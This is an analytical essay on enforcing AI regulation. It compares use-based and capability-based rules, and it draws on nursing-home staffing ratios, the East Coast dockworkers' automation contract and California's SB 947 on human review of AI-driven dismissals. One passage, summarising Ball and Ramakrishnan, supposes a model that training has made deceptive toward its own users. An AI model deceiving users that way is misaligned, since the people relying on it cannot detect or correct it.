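# Enforcing limits on how firms use AI, compared with limits on what AI can do

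## Rules on use and rules on capability

Governments can limit AI by restricting what firms do with it or by restricting the technology itself. California has done both. SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). SB 53, passed a year earlier, applies to companies that train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The largest of them must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The two laws hardly overlap. An employer can violate SB 947 with a simple program that scores workers, because the definitions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) cover statistical modeling as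 well as machine learning. SB 53 applies to a company as soon as it starts a large enough training run, before anyone has used the model.

SB 947 is a use-based rule, which limits what a firm may do with AI regardless of what the system can do. Such rules apply mainly to the deployer, the firm that uses the system. SB 53 is a capability-based control, which applies because of what a system can do or a measurable proxy for that, such as the computing power used to train it (training compute) or the performance of the chips. These controls apply mainly to the developer, the firm that builds the model, or to the chip seller.

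Use-based rules take three main forms. A staffing ratio requires a minimum number of human workers or hours per patient, machine or other unit of work, which limits how many people a firm can replace, however good the software gets. A task prohibition bars firms from letting AI perform or decide a named task. SB 947 is a mild example, because it still allows software to contribute to a dismissal. A sector ban prohibits some kind of AI use throughout an industry or setting. The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and California restricted emotion-inferring surveillance of workers on the day Newsom signed SB 947. The forms overlap somewhat (a ban on reading emotions at work is also a ban on a task), but they differ in what an inspector has to find. An inspector needs a headcount to enforce a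 staffing ratio, and evidence of how somebody reached a particular decision to enforce a task prohibition. For a sector ban, finding the tool in use can be enough.

### The case for regulating use

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argues for rules on use. Writing for the firm in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) says that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but has no separate rules for making hammers. The internet developed under the same arrangement. Lawmakers left the underlying protocols alone and held the people who built on them responsible for what they did. Perault adds that rules on development would favor large companies because they can assign dozens of lawyers to compliance and startups can't.

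The AI researcher Jeremy Howard had made a similar argument, quoted in Willison (2024). He said that the maker of a web browser or a word processor can't guarantee that nobody will use it for harm, and that if the law required this guarantee from model developers, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would build general tools. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group on the other side of the debate, lists NVIDIA and IBM among those who want existing regulators to oversee AI industry by industry. "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use," an article published in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in February 2026, has a title that roughly sums up the whole camp's position.

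Several of these advocates would save money if they won the argument. The academic version is more careful and doesn't depend on anyone's interest in light regulation. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) starts from older systems that did one job, such as scoring loan applicants or screening tenants. Those systems all supported decisions about people, so they shared a set of risks, and regulators could write common rules on discrimination, notice and explanation. The uses of a general-purpose model don't share risks in this way. The same model can write a children's story with unsuitable material, draft a contract that invents a precedent or leaks a client's secrets, and write code with security holes. The paper calls rules that cover all these uses at the level of the model "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because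 they must leave out the details that make each use worrying. They rely instead on technical properties like size and training compute, which are easy to measure but reveal little about harm.

Testing faces the same difficulty. An evaluator can check a loan-scoring system against loans whose outcome is already known, but a general-purpose model has no single right answer to check against, and its results vary with the prompt, the fine-tuning and the organization around it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) therefore argues that regulators should evaluate AI continuously in real use, as they do drivers and doctors, because no certificate issued before release can cover every tool and context the system will encounter.

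Wang and colleagues would accept a technical trigger as a last resort, on three conditions: a rule that ignores the technology is impractical for the risk in question; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself; and the trigger's benefits outweigh its harms. Their example is help with biological weapons. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, likewise keep compute as a secondary trigger for closer scrutiny, although they mainly argue that context matters more, just as a small car driven by a teenager at 90 miles an hour is more dangerous than a large truck at 10. The serious version of the use-based position is therefore that most rules should govern use, with room for capability-based controls on the worst risks.

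### The surveillance objection

The best-known objection to rules on use is that enforcing them requires watching everyone's use. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in 2024 that regulating "use" or "risk" sounds friendly to markets but often ends up far broader than regulating the technology. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz went further in a passage that appears in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. He wrote that regulators would need "to check on everyone's 'use' of everything", which would naturally lead to universal surveillance. He argued that the lab or manufacturer can handle a rule on the technology by itself, leaving everyone else free.

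Dean Ball, the policy writer behind Hyperdimensional, replied that this confuses conduct rules with rules on AI use. A conduct rule forbids an act, such as fraud or theft, regardless of the tool. A use rule forbids using AI for a task in a given setting, even if the task is lawful without AI. For example, a teacher may guess from a pupil's face that the pupil is sad, but the EU bans schools from using software to do this. Ball favors conduct rules and thinks European-style use rules are a mistake.

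The distinction matters a good deal for enforcement because general conduct rules and limits on how firms use AI require different proof. A fraud prosecutor has to show that somebody deceived a victim, and it makes little difference whether AI wrote the fraudulent letter. An inspector enforcing a task prohibition has to show that AI did the task, or that the person who was supposed to decide didn't. Perault's examples are mostly existing conduct rules, so people who would oppose a staffing ratio or a task prohibition can still use "regulate use" as a slogan.

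The surveillance charge seems exaggerated as a prediction about rules on firms. Tax offices and labor inspectorates don't watch every ledger or shift; they sample, follow up complaints and punish some of what they find. Critics have also made the charge against rules on capability. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to critics who called a proposal to track AI chips a "global panopticon". But Mowshowitz is right that rules on use could cover far more firms. The United States has perhaps five to ten companies at the frontier of AI development, while the potential deployers include every insurer, hospital and employer in the country. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, argued that nobody can count the uses of a general-purpose model, so regulating them one at a time is a losing game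 of whac-a-mole.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think that supporters of use rules and supporters of capability rules both want to regulate the wrong thing. Their example of a flawed use rule is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions materially affected someone's access to jobs, credit, insurance and the like. It defined "decision" so broadly that a small business posting a job advertisement on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the post.

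Their deeper objection is that some dangers come from the model itself rather than from how it is used. If training has produced a model that deceives people, its users can't be expected to notice, and they may well be the people it deceives. Model-based rules, however, rely on a proxy that goes out of date, and if dangerous properties triggered the rules directly, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

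Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate the large developer as an entity. Their illustrative statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They base the approach on financial regulation. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers are more like banks, since some risks, such as the theft of an algorithm or the sabotage of a safety system by a badly vetted employee, are not properties of any model. Risks can also come from internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, inside the company.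 If a developer used an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, the risks would depend as much on its staff, its other systems and its strategy as on the model.

Dangerous capabilities may spread to firms well behind the frontier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this gap in the proposal. A developer might also split its spending among several companies so that none of them reaches $1 billion, but they think the law can close this loophole. Courts and regulators already have tests for treating related companies as one, including the "integrated enterprise" test in labor law and the tests for common control in banking. With so few firms at the frontier, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect attempts to be obvious. SB 53 takes a similar precaution. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including the revenue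 of affiliates under common control. Because SB 53 also has a trigger based on the model, it is a hybrid of the two approaches.

Entity-based regulation does not replace use-based rules, though. An insurer or a hospital that rents a model spends far less than $1 billion on AI research, and Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly exclude narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims. Whatever a legislature decides about the largest developers, it still has to decide what everyone else may do with AI and how to check whether they comply.

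### The neglected half of the argument

Nearly all of this debate is about whether to regulate use or capability. Enforcement gets less attention, and people tend to raise it as a flaw in the other side's proposal. Perault gives it one paragraph, which acknowledges that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may need to share information. Wang and colleagues raise evasion as a weakness of technology-specific rules. When the EU regulated crops made by recombinant DNA techniques, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which alter genes at random and fell outside the rules. This is substitution, reaching the restricted result by a route that the rule doesn't cover. Firms can get around rules on use in the same way, for example by having software recommend a decision that it isn't allowed to make.

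The analogies that make use rules attractive leave out the hard part, which is detecting violations. A person hit with a hammer knows it happened, and a police officer can see a speeding car and read its number plate. But when an AI system refuses someone's insurance claim, the refusal letter looks the same as if a person had made the decision.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, are an exception to the neglect. They ask how a firm could comply with the wording of the EU's AI Act while defeating its purpose, a practice they call "avoision", between avoidance and evasion. They cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines run up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, so a firm has reason both to escape the duties and to stay within the letter of the law. One historical parallel is a 2001 Chrysler car, which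 the company designed to count as a "light truck" and so meet less burdensome environmental requirements than a passenger car. This is an example of relabeling, which means changing the name or formal category of a tool, job or purpose so that the rule no longer applies, while the activity stays the same. For AI, they expect firms to add "human veneers", people who sit on top of a system so that it no longer looks autonomous. Most of this is hypothesis, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge, because the Act was too new for there to be much evidence of how firms respond to it.

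### Four tests and an invented insurer

Four questions help in judging whether a regulator can enforce a given rule, of either kind.

- Definition: is it clear what the rule covers?
- Observation: can an outsider see a breach?
- Substitution: is there an uncovered route to the same result?
- Sanction: does a breach cost more than it gains?

Legislators have begun to consider verifiability. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions each year, to aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify.

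A hypothetical insurer uses AI to settle claims. The system reads each file, works out what the policy covers and sends the claimant an offer or a refusal. It refuses 30,000 claims a year. The state then enacts a task prohibition that bars AI from refusing a claim and requires a person to decide.

It is hard to define when a system has refused a claim. It might offer $40 on a claim for $9,000, or keep asking for documents until the claimant gives up. The state can write a broader rule that forbids AI from doing anything that materially affects a claim, but then it has the same problem as Texas, and software that only sorts incoming mail may be illegal.

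Observing compliance is harder still. The refusal letter will carry an employee's name whether or not the employee read the file. To find out, an inspector needs records that only the insurer or its software supplier holds, such as how long the file was open on the employee's screen and how often employees overrule the system.

The insurer could leave refusals to people and have the system reduce every offer instead, or it could rename the system a drafting assistant and have staff send out its drafts. The cheapest option is probably nominal human review, in which a person formally approves the machine's decision without examining it.

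A penalty deters cheating only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the gain. Suppose a proper review takes 20 minutes and an employee costs $50 an hour. Reviewing 30,000 refusals properly then takes 10,000 hours and costs $500,000 a year. Nominal review at 20 seconds a file costs a little over $8,000, so the insurer saves about $490,000 by cheating. If the chance of having to pay the penalty is one in twenty in any year, the penalty has to be above $9.8 million. If inspectors caught half of all offenders, just under $1 million would be enough. These figures are made up, but in general, the less likely offenders are to be caught, the larger the penalty has to be. The calculation also leaves out whatever the insurer saves by wrongly refusing claims that a careful reviewer would have approved, which could easily be the larger amount.

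Other rules would have different weaknesses. A staffing ratio, such as one claims examiner for every 2,000 claims, is much easier to define and to check against the payroll, but it doesn't guarantee that the examiners do anything useful. A ban on AI throughout claims handling avoids disputes over what counts as a refusal but creates new ones over what counts as AI. A capability-based control might not affect the insurer at all, because it would bind the model's developer, and a model far too small to reach any compute threshold can still refuse claims.

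### What older fields of law can show

Use-based rules on AI have little enforcement record yet, and SB 947 does not take effect until July 2027. Evidence therefore has to come from fields where governments have long policed conduct inside firms, and three are especially useful.

Labor inspectors have for generations checked how many people were on a shift, how long they worked and who did which job. Enforcing a staffing ratio or a task prohibition requires roughly the same checks. Privacy law's purpose limitation rule bars a firm from using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. In one respect this is the closest match to AI, because a customer database looks the same after a forbidden use as before it, so the regulator has to reconstruct what people did with it. Export control, unlike the other two, has used rules on capability and rules on use side by side. Its list-based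 controls depend on a product's technical specifications, much as a compute threshold does, while its end-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the product or on who the buyer is.

The comparison is weak in at least two places. The first is that AI is easy to copy and redirect. A nurse can't be on two wards at once, and a machine tool has to be physically shipped across a border. A firm can copy a model file in minutes or rent the same model from another supplier. Wang and colleagues point out that prompting alone can adapt a general-purpose model to a new task, so moving from a permitted use to a forbidden one may take only a few lines of text. Substitution is therefore likely to be easier than in any of the older fields, and the evasion rates found there are better treated as a minimum for AI than as a forecast.

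AI use also leaves different evidence from human work. Workers remember what happened on a shift, and those who resent it sometimes report it. When software does the work, there may be no witness, and the person affected may never learn that a machine was involved. But software can record every file it opens and every answer it gives, in more detail than any timesheet. Whether AI is harder or easier to inspect than a hospital ward depends on who keeps the records, whether they can alter them, and whether an inspector has the right to see them.

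## Staffing ratios and what firms substitute

American nursing homes have long had staffing ratios, which an inspector can check against payroll records. By 2003, 36 states had set a minimum, according to a 2017 review by the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which campaigns for older and disabled patients. Economists have since found that when the rules changed, homes generally hired more staff, but mostly the cheaper kinds that counted toward the minimum, and cut back on workers who didn't count.

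### How a ratio works

A staffing ratio has a numerator (the workers who count), a denominator (the unit of work, such as a patient or a machine) and a period over which the firm may average the two. For nursing homes, many states use hours per resident day, which is the hours care staff work in a day divided by the number of residents. ASPE, the planning office of the US health department, describes two alternatives, staff per resident and staff per bed. The industry prefers hours because they give homes more flexibility, while residents' advocates find staff per resident easier to understand and monitor.

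Suppose a home with 100 residents must provide at least 3.5 hours of care per resident per day, or 350 hours in total. Registered nurses work 60 of those hours, licensed practical nurses (who have less training) work 40, and nurse aides (who have the least) work 250. If the home replaces 20 registered-nurse hours with 20 aide hours, the total is still 350 and the home still complies. If a registered nurse costs $45 an hour and an aide $20 (both invented figures), this saves $500 a day, or about $180,000 a year.

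Averaging over a week gives the home more flexibility in scheduling. It could schedule 370 hours on each weekday and 300 on each weekend day and still average exactly 350 a day. Vermont calculated its ratio over a week, while other states calculated theirs over 24 hours to protect weekend staffing. *Association of Staffing Instability With Quality of Nursing Home Care* points out that most studies also use average staffing, although daily figures show different patterns. Some states also set ratios by shift. Homes there moved staff to nights and weekends, presumably as those states intended, but this left fewer people on the day shift.

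### What nursing homes did

Chen and Grabowski (2014), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, studied two states that tightened their rules. In 2000, California raised its minimum from 3.0 to 3.2 hours and stopped counting each hour worked by a registered or licensed practical nurse as two. In 2002, Ohio raised its minimum from 1.6 to 2.75 hours. The researchers followed individual homes from 1996 to 2006, compared them with homes in other states, and looked separately at homes that had started with low and high staffing.

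Total nursing hours per resident rose by about 5 percent on average. The nursing mix became less skilled, because registered-nurse hours fell while the hours of practical nurses and aides rose. Homes also employed fewer people in housekeeping, food service and activities, which the rules did not cover.

Both states gave every hour of direct care the same weight, so nursing homes had good reason to meet the requirement with their lowest-paid staff. California's reform may have strengthened that incentive. The old rule counted each hour of a registered nurse's work as two, which partly offset the nurse's higher wage. Ending the double count closed a loophole but also removed a reason to employ nurses.

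Homes responded differently depending on their initial staffing levels. Those in the lowest quarter added workers of all three kinds. Those in the highest quarter cut aides and made the largest cuts to support staff, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy's account of the study. These cuts are odd, because many of these homes presumably had no need to hire anyone. Perhaps the legal minimum became a target, and homes well above it saw less reason to keep their staffing that high.

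Residents still seem to have benefited in some ways. The share of homes with a severe deficiency, a serious violation found by inspectors, fell by 60 percent, although the average number of deficiencies per home rose from 7.9 to 8.6. Fewer residents developed contractures, which are stiffened joints caused by lack of movement. Rates of pressure ulcers, physical restraint, catheter use and antipsychotic medication did not change. These clinical measures don't cover meals or activities, where homes were making cuts.

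In *Nursing Home Staffing Requirements and Input Substitution*, Bowblis and Hyer (2013) studied the support staff. They combined federal inspection data from 1999 to 2004 with each state's requirements, and compared each home with itself over time. When states required more direct-care staff or more licensed nurses, homes reduced all three kinds of support staff: housekeeping, food service and activities. This is an example of what economists call a multitasking problem. The regulator wants many things from a home but sets standards for only some of them, so the home cuts back on the rest.

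How far nursing homes substitute aides for licensed staff depends partly on their funding. In a 2011 nationwide study, also reviewed by the Center for Medicare Advocacy, John Bowblis found that homes relying heavily on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, responded to higher staffing minimums by employing more registered nurses. Homes that relied on it less cut licensed staff. Bowblis suggested that these homes met the required total with aides because they couldn't raise their other income to cover the cost of compliance.

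The largest recent study, by Rachel Werner and three colleagues, appeared in Health Affairs in March 2026 and covered nearly 6,900 nursing homes in 22 states from 2010 to 2023. Eleven of those states had no staffing mandate during that period. Penn LDI, the health economics institute that Werner directs, reports that mandates raised staffing without causing the closures the industry had long predicted. Labor costs rose by roughly $273,000 a year, while net patient revenue rose by about $546,000. Werner called the revenue increase something of a mystery. Homes may have taken more patients with better-paying insurance, states may have raised their Medicaid rates, or owners may have stopped hiding some of their profits in related companies.

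Practical nurses and aides again accounted for most of the increase in staff. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit aged-care providers, notes that the study did not investigate whether homes paid for the extra staff by cutting housekeeping, kitchen staff or activities, or by taking fewer Medicaid residents. LeadingAge has an interest here because its members would have to pay for a mandate, but its point is fair, particularly given what Bowblis and Hyer found. The study is therefore good evidence against the prediction of mass closures, but weaker evidence about what residents lost in exchange.

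Counting nurses and less qualified carers together may cause the same problem elsewhere. *Implementation of national staffing standards in two South African long-term care facilities* describes homes under a standard that combines them. One home needed 16 staff and had 22, and the other needed 24 and had 37, both with fewer nurses and more caregivers. Two homes are too few to show how common this is.

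A ratio can also be too low to matter. Ohio set aside $13 million to help nursing homes meet its new minimum, but only 19 applied and the state spent $1 million. When Missouri abolished its ratio, staffing did not fall. Some people there thought the change made it easier for inspectors to cite understaffed homes, because they could use the federal requirement for "sufficient" staff. A precise number makes breaches easier to prove, but it also protects a firm that meets the number and is still understaffed.

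If the law requires the imaginary insurer to have one claims examiner for every 2,000 claims, the insurer can still replace everyone else with software, including the people who train the examiners and check their work. It can also fill the examiner posts with the least experienced people who qualify. An inspector who counted only examiners would miss both changes.

### Separate minimums, and the rule that never took effect

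The obvious fix is to set a minimum for each kind of worker, as Pennsylvania did for nursing homes in July 2023. According to Penn LDI, the state required one practical nurse per 25 residents and one aide per 12 during the day, plus one registered nurse per 250 residents at all times. A home with 100 residents therefore needed four practical nurses, nine aides and one registered nurse on the day shift, and it couldn't replace the practical nurses with extra aides.

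The federal standard that the Biden administration completed in 2024 used hours instead. It required a total of 3.48 hours per resident day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, according to Penn LDI. Homes could choose how to staff the remaining 0.48 hours, which regulators added in the final rule, according to Altarum's *Nursing Home Staffing Shortages and the New Federal Nursing Home Standards*.

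The invented home with 100 residents would have needed 55 registered-nurse hours, 245 aide hours and 348 hours in total. Its original schedule would have passed. After the swap, it would have failed because it had only 40 registered-nurse hours, even though the total hadn't changed. It could have swapped five registered-nurse hours for aide hours, or cut its kitchen staff by any amount, and still have passed. Separate minimums therefore limit substitution but don't prevent it.

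The standard never took effect, so its results can't be measured. Industry groups sued, Congress delayed it by a decade in 2025, and the Trump administration then repealed it, effective February 2026. In a public comment opposing the repeal, Werner (2026) wrote that 83 percent of US nursing homes had been below the minimum for at least half of 2023, and two-thirds for the whole year. She projected that meeting it would save about 13,000 lives a year. Her figures also help explain the opposition, since the standard would have forced most of the industry to hire, while Ohio's minimum required little of most homes.

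Firms can avoid a staffing ratio by changing their size as well as their staff. California required nursing homes with at least 100 beds to have a registered nurse on duty around the clock. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *California nursing homes cluster just below a staffing-rule cutoff*, Cheng and League (2026) examined historical records in *Avoiding Regulation* and found that homes were 158 times as likely to report 99 beds as 100. Inspectors can count beds, but homes still found it worthwhile to have one fewer to avoid the rule. Cheng and League estimate that this avoidance restricted capacity, while the rule added little registered-nurse staffing in the homes that stayed above the cutoff.

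### One operator per crane

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts have a staffing ratio written specifically for automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), struck for three days in October 2024 and returned to work with automation still unsettled. Fortune (2025) reported that the eventual deal would give ports more leeway to introduce technology but require them to hire when they did. The union and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the employers' group, signed the final text, the *Master Contract*, in March 2025. It runs until September 2030.

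The contract bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment. It defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so a machine that needs a person for any part of its work may fall outside the ban. FreightWaves, a trade news site, reported the same wording during negotiations for the earlier 2018 contract, and employers kept automating under it. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, cranes travel part of their path without human input and workers lift and place containers by video, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Employers can therefore assign several cranes to one worker.

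The new ratio deals with that practice more directly. Each gantry crane that employers deploy in the container yard after the signing must have at least one operator while the terminal is handling both ships and trucks. The operator can work remotely but must control the cargo's vertical and horizontal movement. When the terminal is handling only ships, local negotiators decide how many operators it needs, subject to approval by the national union and USMX. The clause sets no minimum when only the truck gate is open. A terminal could therefore try to separate its truck hours from its ship hours, though it would still have to negotiate staffing for the ship hours.

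Labor Notes, a publication for union activists, objected that one job per semi-automated crane is still less human labor than the docks would need without semi-automation, since employers traditionally assigned one or more operators to each crane. Labor Notes wrote this before the full contract was public and expected the new jobs to extend to cranes already in place. But the final text keeps existing rail-mounted cranes at their current staffing, so the union gained less on this point than early reports suggested.

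The objection is right about labor per crane, but the number of jobs also depends on how much cargo the port handles. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that nearly doubled its volume after installing modern gantry cranes, while its daily workforce grew from about 600 to nearly 1,200. If those figures are right, labor per container hardly changed, and the cranes mainly saved land. However, USMX represents the employers and chose this example while arguing for the cranes, and some of the extra cargo may have come from other ports, which would have lost jobs.

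Most other new technology must go through a joint procedure before an employer can buy it. The employer describes the technology and proposes staffing for it, and the local parties have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a national committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to resolve the dispute before it goes to binding arbitration. The union's executive vice president, Dennis Daggett, said that new technology would require mutual consent and would not reduce staffing or hours, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. But the contract's technology article commits employers to protecting the workforce only in general terms, and an arbitrator can set staffing levels that the union opposes.

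The contract also lets the union check what employers are doing. The union can request an audit of any technology that has completed the procedure, and the two sides jointly choose the outside auditor. For clerical work, where the contract prohibits automation and AI altogether, a few union clerks get read-only access to the terminal's software and can review who has entered or changed information. USMX's *Memorandum of Settlement* requires all ports to report rosters, hours and wages to a central data system. Few outside inspectors have this much access to a firm. But the parties say they are still committed to "developing a verifiable system" for auditing the jobs that technology creates, which suggests that they don't have one yet.

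A terminal operator that breaks the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day into the local container royalty fund, which supplements dockworkers' pay. This could be too little to deter a large terminal. The top basic wage has been $54 an hour since October 2026, so an eight-hour shift costs $432 before benefits and overtime. Labor Notes reports that the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes. If a terminal with 36 such cranes assigned four to each crane operator instead of one, it would need 9 crane operators instead of 36 and would save $11,664 a shift. With two shifts a day, the savings would be more than twice the penalty, so the terminal would come out ahead even if the auditor caught every violation. But the union can also withhold its labor if a terminal operator refuses to acknowledge a violation, and a port that can't unload ships loses far more than $10,000 a day.

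The West Coast union accepted much more automation. Its contract recognizes that robotic terminals will displace traditional dock work, and gives the union the work of maintaining and repairing the machines, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025). The contract also guarantees pay for registered workers who can't get full-time work. Protecting incomes avoids some of the difficulty of specifying how many people a machine needs, but it doesn't keep a person at the controls. If an AI rule is meant to ensure human oversight, the East Coast approach is the closer model.

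### What to count when the worker is software

The crane ratio has a big advantage over a ratio for AI because an employer can't merge ten cranes into one. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, has no natural boundary. It may run as one long process or start dozens of copies of itself, each doing a small part of the job.

Suppose a law requires one human supervisor for every 50 agents. A firm with 100 agents needs two supervisors. If it merges them into 10 agents that each do ten times as much, it needs only one supervisor, or none if the law doesn't round up, though the same model may be doing the same work on the same computers. Engineers combine and split agents for ordinary reasons of speed and cost, so the firm may not be trying to evade the law, and an inspector would have trouble proving bad faith.

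A tighter definition could count each running copy of the model, but one copy can handle many tasks at once, and a faster copy can do more in an hour. Nursing hours are a decent measure because one nurse can do only so much in an hour, and software has no comparably stable limit.

Legislators could instead use the amount of work or its cost as the denominator. Suppose the insurer handles 200,000 claims a year, refuses 30,000 of them, runs 5,000 agents and spends $10 million on AI. Each rule in the table initially requires 100 examiners. The last column shows how many each rule requires after the change, with the insurer still handling 200,000 claims.

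| One examiner for every | What changes | Examiners required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 agents | The insurer merges every ten agents into one | 10 |
| 300 refusals | It turns 10,000 refusals into token offers | 67 |
| $100,000 of AI spending | The price of AI halves | 50 |
| 2,000 claims | Any of the above | 100 |

Counting decisions is attractive because people outside the firm receive them. A claimant knows when a refusal arrives, and a regulator can compare the insurer's total with complaints. Decisions are also close to what the public worries about. But the firm still controls what it calls a decision, and it can cover a whole batch of claims with one. If the rule covers approvals too, thousands of trivial ones may take up the examiners' time. Preventing all this would require a fairly detailed definition.

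Spending is easier to find in a company's accounts, and it covers AI work that doesn't end in a decision. But the Center for Health Care Strategies' *Understanding Nursing Home Spending and Staff Levels* found no association between the share of revenue that nursing homes spent on nursing staff and the hours of care residents received. This may be partly because poorer homes have less revenue. *Nursing Home Staffing Expenditures and Levels are Impaired by High Medicaid Payer-Mix* reports that homes where Medicaid covered at least 86 percent of resident days spent 41.5 percent of revenue on staffing, compared with 36.9 percent where it covered less than half. The homes with more Medicaid coverage still spent less per resident day, so a rule based on the share of revenue would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

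AI spending would be an even less stable denominator. When prices fall, the same budget buys more AI work, so each piece of work gets less human supervision without anyone breaking the rule. A company could also buy AI from a subsidiary at an artificially low price. Werner's suspicion about related companies in the nursing home business suggests that regulators would have trouble detecting this.

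Cases seem the best denominator where they exist. A claim, a patient or a loan application usually comes from outside the firm, and the firm can't reduce the number much without turning away business. The count doesn't depend on how many agents work on the case or what they cost. An insurer could still lower it by treating a crash with three injured people as one claim. Cases also differ in difficulty, which is why Minnesota and Wisconsin adjusted their nursing home ratios for residents' needs. Such adjustments make a ratio fairer but also let firms dispute how cases are classified.

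Some AI work doesn't divide into obvious cases that a staffing ratio could count. An agent that writes software or runs experiments might produce one large change or a hundred small ones, and neither number is a good measure of how much supervision it needs. Staffing ratios are therefore more promising for insurers and hospitals than for the companies that build AI.

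## Task prohibitions and the human signature

A staffing ratio requires firms to employ people but gives those people no say over what the software decides. Most task prohibitions try to give them that say. They usually allow AI to gather evidence, score a case and recommend an outcome, but require a person to make the decision. Legislators like this arrangement because firms keep much of the saving from automation and somebody remains responsible for the result. But a firm can comply with little more than a signature, so the rule's effect depends heavily on what the person has to do before signing.

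### What SB 947 requires

The enacted text of California's SB 947, available from CalMatters, bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee from July 1, 2027. No other US state has such a ban, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. An employer may still rely *primarily* on the system if it directs a person to corroborate the decision. The law is therefore weaker than the ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone described in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

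The reviewer can corroborate the automated decision system's output with the data "collected or used to produce" it, or with other relevant information, such as personnel files, samples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it's inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. If the dismissal goes ahead, the employee receives written notice that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

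The "or" in the corroboration rule matters a great deal. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for 50 minutes on Tuesday. The reviewer finds the 50 idle minutes in the scanner log and corroborates the recommendation. The log wouldn't show whether a jammed conveyor belt had caused the delay, but a reviewer who checked nothing else would apparently have complied with the rule. In *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), CDF Labor Law, a firm that advises employers, tells them that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews. This is sensible advice for an employer that expects a dispute, but the act lists these only as sources the reviewer may use.

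The act defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". Another law firm, Fisher Phillips, noted in *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* that the previous year's bill gave no clear guidance on where to draw the line between the two. The lower boundary of "primarily" may cause more trouble, because the duties to corroborate and notify begin there and the employer judges for itself whether it has crossed that boundary. An employee who receives no notice can't tell whether the employer used no system or used one and decided that it hadn't relied on it primarily.

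The burden of proof makes up for some of this. Once somebody shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer with no records of its review would struggle to prove either. But somebody must first discover the system, and the employee, who can't sue under the act, must then interest a public official in the case.

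### What changed after the veto

Employees would have had a better chance of discovering the system under SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have required employers to tell workers about a system at least 30 days before first using it for decisions about their jobs, and to keep an up-to-date list of all such systems. HR Dive reported that Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would cover even innocuous tools. He also thought forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would partly address the problem, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025).

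SB 947 doesn't require advance notice or a list of systems. Newsom's complaint about innocuous tools was reasonable, since the definition of a system is very broad, but an inspector would ask for a list first. He seems to dislike advance notice in general. On the day he signed SB 947, he vetoed a bill requiring public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

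The new act also protects fewer people. SB 947 covers employees, whereas SB 7 also covered independent contractors and "deactivation", app companies' term for cutting off a driver or courier. The successive versions at CalMatters show that a single late amendment removed deactivation from the main duties and replaced the worker's right to a copy of 12 months of data with the right to a description. The word "deactivation" still appears once, in the clause on the burden of proof, probably by accident.

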